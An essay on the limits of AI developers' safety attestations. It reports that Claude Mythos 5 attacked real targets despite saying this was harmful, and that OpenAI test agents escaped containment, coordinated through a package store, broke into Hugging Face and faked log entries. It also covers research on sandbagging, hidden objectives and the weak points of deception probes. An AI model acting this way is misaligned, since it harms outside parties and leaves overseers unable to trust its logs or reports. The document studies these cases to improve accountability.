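### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that a model's answers about its aims can be a poor guide to its conduct. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs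 the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs, and in others they stopped it and asked about the target.

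After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it carry on, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

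The model was not necessarily lying when it answered. Järviniemi and colleagues think it used a kind of motivated reasoning, because its reasons were poor and the clearly invalid ones all suggested that the target was simulated. They suspect that its training favoured finishing tasks, and that what it learned about good conduct carried over better to answering questions than to long tasks. They did not have the training data to check this.

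A model that processes benefit claims could fail in the same way. When asked, it might correctly say that it shouldn't refuse applicants because a tax record is missing, then refuse some for that reason halfway through a long batch of claims. The developer could truthfully report the model's answer, but the answer would be weak evidence of how the model behaves. The replay doesn't show how often this would happen in a welfare office, since all the experiments concerned cybersecurity challenges.

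The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, whereas its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

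### Looking inside the model

People who think developers can vouch for a model's aims rely mainly on developers' ability to examine more than its behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not.

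Seth and Sankarapu treat this as evidence that internal access works, and complain that independent verifiers rarely have it. Developers do have it, so the experiment also supports the idea that a developer could discover its model's aims. But every team examined a model that had a hidden aim. A developer that wants to declare a model free of hidden aims also needs to know how often its methods wrongly report such aims and how often they miss them.

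In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models and trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, using transcripts, varied prompts and the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would typically get two or three right.

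Further training did help show what a model could do. After the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of a task, it performed at its full ability. Some models that hadn't been sandbagging improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been. But a developer that wants to report what its model can do may not need to know whether the model was sandbagging, because it can train the model on a few examples before measuring its performance. No equivalent method exists for removing a hidden aim that nobody has identified.

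The experiment involved only one team of auditors, and the people who trained the sandbagging models were trying to fool it. Models that learn to sandbag by accident may be easier to catch. Passwords may also have made the hidden abilities easier to bring out than in a model that hid them for its own reasons.

### Probes for deception

Researchers can look for signs of deception in individual answers instead of judging a model as a whole. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. Researchers train the probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers, and it learns which patterns of activity go with deception. This requires access to the model's internals.

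In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe could catch at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers when set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite similar figures. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

Suppose the benefits model writes a million explanations a year, of which 1,000 are deceptive. If the corrected rates held, the probe would catch 732 of them, miss 268 and wrongly flag 9,990 honest explanations. Staff could usefully review the flagged explanations, although only about 7 per cent would be deceptive. But a developer could not say that an explanation was honest just because the probe did not flag it.

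Those figures come from models that researchers had instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. Some assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. A detector's score is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On the 13 trained models, the typical score of the 2025 type of probe fell from 85 to 52 per cent, and the score of Cooney and colleagues' new probe fell from 81 to 65 per cent.

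A second AI system that read the models' written reasoning did better, at 82 per cent, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model that had learned to keep such things out of its reasoning, like the one in Google's training accident, would be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other tools, but can't yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

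Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can properly measure how well such detectors work. Testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as strategic deception, and they point out that these are lacking. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself to decide. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically.

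The model might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have learned a habit that was rewarded. Without knowing which, researchers can't say whether a good detector of strategic deception should have flagged the behavior. Even without knowing the model's motives, a welfare agency could still discover the bias by comparing outcomes for similar applicants from different countries.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to combine several kinds of internal evidence and let an independent verifier try to reproduce it. They would require, among other things, a probe that ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one at least 95 per cent of the time. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested reached about 75 per cent on the models trained to lie. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, for example, evaluators using only behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives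 before release.

### Signing a smaller claim

A developer that can't truthfully make the strongest claims can still make narrower ones, as Seth and Sankarapu agree. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried making narrower claims about software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was originally part of an art installation whose film changed with the viewer's expression. They assessed only reliability and fairness, two of the six areas in an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

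Their first assessment found that the test data included too little information about people's race and age to judge fairness. They changed the data, improved the model and then judged that it met the criteria in both areas. They did not claim that it complied with the EU's AI Act, partly because the official European standards were incomplete.

Developers can also make better use of probes when their claims are narrow. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that probes matched to particular types of deception could considerably outperform one universal probe. A developer might therefore report what it found when testing for one specific type of deception, without making a claim about the model's general honesty.

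The developer could also vouch for the safeguards around the model. Suppose the benefits model wrongly refuses 600 valid claims a year, for whatever reason. If officers recheck a random 2 per cent of refusals, their sample should include about 12 of those cases, which may be enough to reveal a pattern. The developer can describe this check truthfully without knowing the model's aims, but the check works only while the agency has officers to do it.

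Someone might object that no agency asks its case officers to prove that they have no hidden aims. Officers make mistakes and have prejudices, so refusing to use a model until its developer can prove this about it might leave claimants worse off. This is a strong argument for letting a model advise, or decide under supervision, but a weaker one for letting it replace the officers altogether. An officer's prejudice affects that officer's cases, and colleagues may notice it, whereas a fault in a model that had replaced them all could affect every claim in the country, with no officers' decisions to compare against.

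### Who chose the standard

Even perfect evidence would only partly settle whether a model is fit to hold authority. Developers write the standards they train their models to meet. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution for Claude. In a passage that cheema quotes, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Few people would object to that, but a benefits model also has to follow standards that people disagree about.

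Suppose the law reduces payments to couples who live together, and an applicant's partner works in another city and comes home at weekends. The statute may not cover this case. If the agency hasn't decided how to treat it either, the model will read the rule as strictly or generously as it learned to in training. The developer could show that the model follows that standard in 99.9 per cent of cases, but this would not justify letting a software company's reading of the law govern applicants' income.

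In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that expertise alone does not give anyone a right to rule. He called the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy. Estlund accepted that some people know more than others about what governments should do. But he thought that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that people could reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Applied to AI, his argument means that a developer could prove that its model decides claims more accurately than any officer without showing that the model should decide them.

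The developer may reply that it is only selling a tool and doesn't claim a right to rule anyone. That may be legally correct, because the model gets its authority from the agency, which gets its own from the legislature. A claimant may also care more about getting the right decision than about who makes it. But where the law is unclear, people disagree about which decision is right, and a legislature can't be said to have approved an interpretation it never saw.

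The agency could deal with much of this by writing its own rule on weekend couples, publishing it and letting claimants challenge it in court. The developer would then have to vouch only for how reliably its model applied the rule.

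## How developers' safety statements have held up

A developer's interest in a sale is a reason to check its statements, but it doesn't show that they are false. Checking them means comparing what developers have said with what they did. Researchers have tried this for many companies at once, mostly using what the companies publish. A much more detailed comparison became possible for OpenAI after July 2026, when the company had to explain how models it was testing had broken into another firm.

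### What the scorecards measure

By 2024, 16 companies had signed up to voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

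A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company might have had excellent security and preferred not to describe it. Suppose two developers each carry out eight of ten promised measures. If one publishes evidence for all eight and the other for only two, the first scores 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI developers disclose. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may reflect changes in the index, which had new indicators and included several companies for the first time.

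The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its Winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival. The panel used companies' answers to a survey as well as public documents, so a company could improve its grade by answering the survey. The grades also depend on the experts' judgment, and the institute, which chose the experts, campaigns for stricter rules.

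These scores show that developers leave out a great deal, but they are little evidence of whether what developers publish is true. OpenAI had the best score for keeping its White House commitments, and the following year its test environment failed badly. The agency buying a benefits model would learn even less from the scores, since none of them measures how often a model makes a wrong decision about a person.

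### What OpenAI had said about containment

When OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, it relies on the test environment to keep the models out of other people's computers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them.

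OpenAI used a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 model to review the work of coding agents inside the company, and AI News reported that the monitor did not cover less than 0.1 per cent of agent activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted after the breach that it had never monitored the model that escaped. Both statements could be true if the percentage covered coding agents at work and left out models under test. But a reader who saw only the first would reasonably have thought that OpenAI was monitoring nearly everything its models did.

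### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks left notes for one another in Artifactory, found a way through it to the internet, and looked for help on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

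OpenAI's own reports make it possible to compare what its staff knew with what the public heard.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Nothing |
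| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, fix the known holes and restart the tests | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and staff don't detect it | Nothing |
| 16 July | Agents are still attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to the agents, and they connect them to Hugging Face | Nothing |
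| 21 July | Staff continue to investigate | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | Staff are still reviewing how the company responded | OpenAI publishes the warning signs from May and June |

The decision of 27 June is the most damaging entry. OpenAI says in its technical report that responders had already linked the activity to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into other parts of the network. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

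The people responsible for the response in July didn't know how important the message board was, although another team had noticed one in May. Suppose the chief technology officer had signed a statement on 7 July that the tests were isolated. The officer might honestly have believed it, because nobody had passed on what the other team saw. Under a good-faith exception like California's, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to sign without asking that team. A company can therefore have evidence that its statement is wrong without the signer knowing.

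Accounts also differ on how OpenAI discovered the activity. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered it. The company's later timeline partly supports this, since an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation. The attorney general says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Messages between the two companies could show which one alerted the other.

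At least one early mistake made OpenAI look worse than it should have. The first announcement mentioned a "pre-release model", which sounded like a future product, but a week later the company explained that it had never intended to release that model. Other parts of the announcement made the company look better. It described the test environment as highly isolated and left out the signs that staff had seen in May and June. That description and omission would have mattered more to anyone deciding whether to trust the company's safeguards.

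### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

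The researchers also revised OpenAI's initial explanation, which was that all the evidence suggested the models were intent on solving the test. Many agents had already worked out the flag by other means. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale tests of this technique, but they couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated fakes. This matters for any attestation that relies on logs. If the benefits model could alter its own records, finding them in order would give an auditor much weaker evidence than it seemed to.

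OpenAI set the scope of the researchers' work, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could not assess how well the safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. They therefore cannot confirm or refute most of the claims that later became important in California's case.

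The company could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to search transcripts too long for people to read. It did much of the work with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

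To its credit, OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data and shared more than a thousand unedited transcripts. Without that help, an outsider could not have found the fakes or corrected the account of the motive. The investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were honest.

### The incidents OpenAI didn't announce

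On 4 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a German wiki for software developers. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

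OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share such incidents, as Gizmodo reported, and promised a framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. If he is right, OpenAI broke no reporting rule by staying silent. But the public first learned of the episode from people who had pieced together deleted pages, and only later from the company that ran the agents.

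OpenAI also volunteered, in a separate notice, that its models had reached the public internet during tests by two outside partners. But the partners had identified these incidents, so OpenAI was not the only one that knew about them.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, ignored its own policies and put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's report on the filing, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

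Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

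OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company as saying it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that it also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office. Neither article quotes the company disputing the figure of 80.

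The allegations were still untested in early December, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI has admitted the attack and published the warning signs it missed, so some of the underlying facts are not in dispute. The court must still decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. Under the unfair competition law, a court can find a statement fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, so California could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive.

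If both incident counts are right and cover the same kinds of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its losses of control. But one public notice might cover several incidents, and some of the 80 might have been brief or harmless. It also matters when OpenAI found each incident. On 28 July it wrote that it had been finding a "small number" of further cases in which models had used exposed passwords or other credentials. That could have been accurate then and badly out of date by November. A list of discovery dates would show how long the company knew about each incident before telling anyone, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

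### Bad news from Anthropic

OpenAI was right that other developers had the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also revealed intrusions during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

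In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had misbehaved, rather than blaming only the faulty setup. It said they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The admission reflects badly on a product that the company sells to businesses for work with little supervision.

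The disclosures are a little less impressive because the first came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when any developer that had found similar incidents could expect questions about them. Anthropic also investigated itself, so its reassuring finding about concealment deserves more caution than its admission of recklessness.

Anthropic's system cards provide evidence from before the summer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only cases that the documents described in enough detail. The difference may largely reflect how much each company wrote down, so a customer can't conclude from the counts alone that Anthropic's models were seven times as troublesome as OpenAI's.

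Even so, the public has learned some things about Anthropic's models from other sources. In November, several nonprofits sued five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose claims are also allegations, cites an ABC News report that an Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder.

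### A refusal to arm Claude

Most developers avoid the question of authority in their safety statements. Anthropic addressed it directly in February 2026, during a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement.

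Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. His objection was therefore mainly that the models were not fit to hold a particular authority, the power to kill without a person's approval.

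The department said it had no wish to use AI for either purpose but would not let a supplier dictate the terms of lawful operations. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could also keep military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

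Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the designation threatened its business with many other customers. If it had believed its models were reliable enough for these weapons, it would have had a strong commercial reason to say so. Its statement that they were not is therefore considerably more credible than an assurance that Claude was ready would have been.

### When "not fit" is also a sales pitch

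A developer's statement that its model is unfit to hold authority is usually stronger evidence than a statement that it is fit, because a developer with a fit model has little reason to turn away sales. But this holds only if the developer loses something by saying the model is unfit.

A developer sometimes gives up very little by being cautious. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about misuse. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful. OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution may have been sincere, but withholding the model also brought the company a great deal of attention.

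Anthropic also benefited from its refusal. Within days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, and the dispute strengthened the company's reputation for caution with customers who care about it. Amodei's remark also covered frontier systems in general, including his competitors' models. None of this shows that he was wrong, and the company could hardly have counted on gaining more than it stood to lose. But anyone who considers only the lost contract will overestimate how much the statement hurt Anthropic.

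A developer can also use unfavourable statements to protect itself. It might write in its terms of service that nobody should rely on the model for important decisions, while its sales staff encourage an agency to use it for them. The warning doesn't reduce sales and may help the developer in court. A developer might also admit to a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one, or declare a whole class of systems unsafe in the hope of prompting rules that its rivals can't afford to follow.

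A useful warning is specific enough to change what the customer does. "The model can make mistakes" is too general to do this because it applies to every model. If a developer told a welfare agency that the model wrongly refused 4 per cent of applicants with irregular earnings, the agency could send those applicants' claims to an officer.

A developer's refusal to endorse one use of its system doesn't imply that it approves of others. Anthropic's statement about weapons, for example, doesn't mean that it considers Claude fit to decide benefits claims. Wrongly denying benefits does less harm than wrongly killing people, but a benefits agency would still need evidence of how Claude performs on its own claimants' cases.

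### Omission, vagueness and falsehood

Omission is the best-documented failure in this record. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the wiki episode, and the public heard about the warning signs of May and June only after the break-in. The scorecards show gaps at almost every company. An omission can mislead people as badly as a lie, but only if they had reason to expect the information. OpenAI could go so long without disclosing much partly because nobody had promised to announce every loss of control.

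Vagueness is harder to prove because the words are often partly true. Even in its August report, OpenAI said the tests took place in "a secure environment". The environment did have controls, and the agents had to find previously unknown flaws to defeat them. But OpenAI explained in the same report that many workloads shared a single credential for Artifactory, which agents used to communicate and then to gain administrator access. Readers could not tell from the word "secure" which threats the environment was secure against.

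Nobody has yet proved that OpenAI or Anthropic published a safety statement that its leaders knew to be untrue. California may do so if it obtains the internal messages, but OpenAI's account suggests that some of what went wrong happened because one team's knowledge never reached the people in charge. The record supports the suspicion that developers' interests affect which facts they publish and when, but it gives much less support to the view that they invent facts.

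The welfare agency should therefore worry less about a fabricated error rate than about a true one that leaves out difficult cases. If the developer reports one wrongful refusal per thousand valid claims, the agency could ask which claimants the test excluded, how many other tests the developer ran, and whether any of the developer's staff objected to the result.

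## What penalties for false attestation can achieve

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test whether a court can punish a developer for its safety assurances. Even if the state wins, other developers will become more truthful only if they expect to lose more by misleading people than they gain, and only about claims they could have known were false.

### When lying costs more than it earns

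The economist Gary Becker assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay from 1968, that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Polinsky and Shavell express this as a condition in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). If the gain is *g*, the chance of a penalty is *p* and the fine is *f*, an offence is worthwhile when *g* is greater than *pf*, so the fine has to exceed *g*/*p* to deter it.

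Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would earn an extra $500 million from several agencies by falsely declaring its benefits model fit to decide claims alone. Suppose also that half of such falsehoods are discovered and prosecutors win 40 per cent of those cases, so the chance of a penalty is 20 per cent. A fine of $1 billion would then cost the developer $200 million on average, and lying would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make lying unprofitable on average.

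A court might also make the developer give up its profits, as California wants OpenAI to do. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because a developer that loses its profits one time in five still keeps them the other four times. But it would reduce the additional fine needed to $2 billion.

The developer may fear other losses more than the fine. A company worth $1 trillion loses $2.5 billion in market value if its share price falls by 0.25 per cent, so a small fine could still deter it if investors took the court's finding seriously. They might not if the people harmed were benefit claimants and the company kept its contracts.

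In the simplest version of the theory, the state should set the highest fine that offenders can pay and save money on investigators. Polinsky and Shavell point out problems with this, including that severe punishment may make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In the example, raising the chance of a penalty to 40 per cent would halve the necessary fine to $1.25 billion.

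### What the maximum fines amount to

The table applies the same 20 per cent chance to the maximum penalties in California's laws and in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. To deter the $500 million lie, the figure in the last column would have to exceed $500 million.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Average cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Unfair competition law, one violation | $2,500 | $500 |
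| Unfair competition law, 100,000 violations | $250 million | $50 million |
| Unfair competition law, one million violations | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| SB 1047, model with $100 million of computing costs | $10 million, then $30 million | $2 million, then $6 million |
| SB 1047, model with $1 billion of computing costs | $100 million, then $300 million | $20 million, then $60 million |

A single fine under SB 53 could not outweigh a gain of more than $1 million, even if the state caught every lie. Under SB 1047, a first penalty would have reached $2.5 billion only for a model trained with $25 billion of computing power. The bill's main penalties also depended on harm or an imminent threat. If only one lie in ten had led to either, the chance of a penalty would have fallen from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and the necessary fine would have risen from $2.5 billion to $25 billion.

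The unfair competition law has the smallest penalty per violation but can produce the largest total, as the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) illustrates. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had played down or left out the health risks of its pelvic mesh implants in its instructions and marketing. The trial court counted 153,351 violations of the unfair competition law and 121,844 of a false advertising law. It set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million.

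The appeal judges let the trial court count each deceptive communication separately. But they removed nearly $42 million in penalties for conversations and events where Ethicon's representatives spoke to doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the representatives said. An agency buying a benefits model should therefore get the developer's assurances in writing.

Xinhua names two defendants in the OpenAI case, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. At a maximum of $2,500 per violation, 80 violations by each would carry a penalty of up to $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. A false statement in a single sales document might count as one violation and cost $2,500, even if the agency relied on it to decide a million claims.

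Business groups dislike this way of setting penalties. MedTech Dive reported that the US Chamber of Commerce and others backed Johnson & Johnson's appeal, arguing that states were abusing such laws to collect millions for practices that harmed nobody. Their objection is weaker for false statements about safety, because a state that waits for harm acts too late to protect the victims. But a developer can't easily weigh the risk when the penalty could be thousands of dollars or billions, depending on how a judge counts violations.

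### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

Legislators also have to decide what the state must prove. They could require it to show that the developer knew its statement was false, or only that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the state would only have to show that the statement was false.

| What happened before the developer signed | Knowing-falsehood rule | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
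|---|---|---|---|
| Its tests revealed the fault | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| It skipped an obvious test | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| It tested carefully and missed the fault | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| No known test could have found the fault | No penalty | Penalty only if it was unreasonable to claim so much | Penalty |

The threat of a penalty can lead a dishonest developer to tell the truth and a careless one to run tests it would have skipped. A developer that has already done everything anyone knows how to do to check its system can only make a weaker claim or refuse to sign the attestation.

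If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, a developer has a reason to avoid finding out whether its model is fit. Suppose a decisive test costs $2 million and has a 30 per cent chance of showing that the model is unfit. A developer that skips the test can sign without knowingly lying and collect the $500 million. An honest developer that runs the test has a 30 per cent chance of losing that money, so testing costs it $152 million on average.

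A negligence rule can remove this advantage. The developer that skipped the test would face a 6 per cent chance of a fine, because its claim has a 30 per cent chance of being false and the state catches one false claim in five. The fine would have to exceed about $2.53 billion, slightly more than for an outright lie, because it must also outweigh what the developer saves by skipping the test. A court would still have to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and the answer may change within months.

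Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer that question. The developer also has a reason to run any test that is worth its cost, including tests no regulator has thought of. But it may still sign a claim it doubts if it expects to gain more than it loses. With a fine of $2.5 billion, a developer that thought its claim had an even chance of being true would expect to lose $250 million and gain $500 million, so it would sign. The fine would have to be about $50 billion to make the developer sign only when it was at least 95 per cent sure.

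A fine of that size might deter a cautious company from making even a well-supported claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI that gives legal help, warns that relying on liability alone can encourage excessive caution when a new technology's effects are very uncertain.

A state could also punish the harm itself, whatever the developer had said, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out a case for strict criminal liability when AI agents escape their developers' control, comparing the agents to chemicals that leak into waterways. It also gives the counterargument that researchers are already trying to make their systems safe enough.

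Any rule that punishes false statements also encourages vague ones, such as a claim that the model was "rigorously tested". If vague wording reduced the chance of a penalty from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the fine needed to deter a lie worth $500 million would rise from $2.5 billion to $50 billion.

Legislators can limit this by specifying what the developer must claim and which records it must keep. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records until five years after the model went out of use. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets a developer black out trade secrets and other sensitive details in what it publishes, but requires it to keep the originals for five years. A prosecutor who suspected a false statement could at least compare it with the records the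 developer had kept.

### Companies that cannot pay

A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they can't fully pay what a court says they owe. Suppose a small supplier with $40 million in assets builds the benefits system on a model it bought from a frontier developer. If the supplier had a 20 per cent chance of being fined $2.5 billion, its expected loss would be at most $8 million, and doubling the fine wouldn't increase it.

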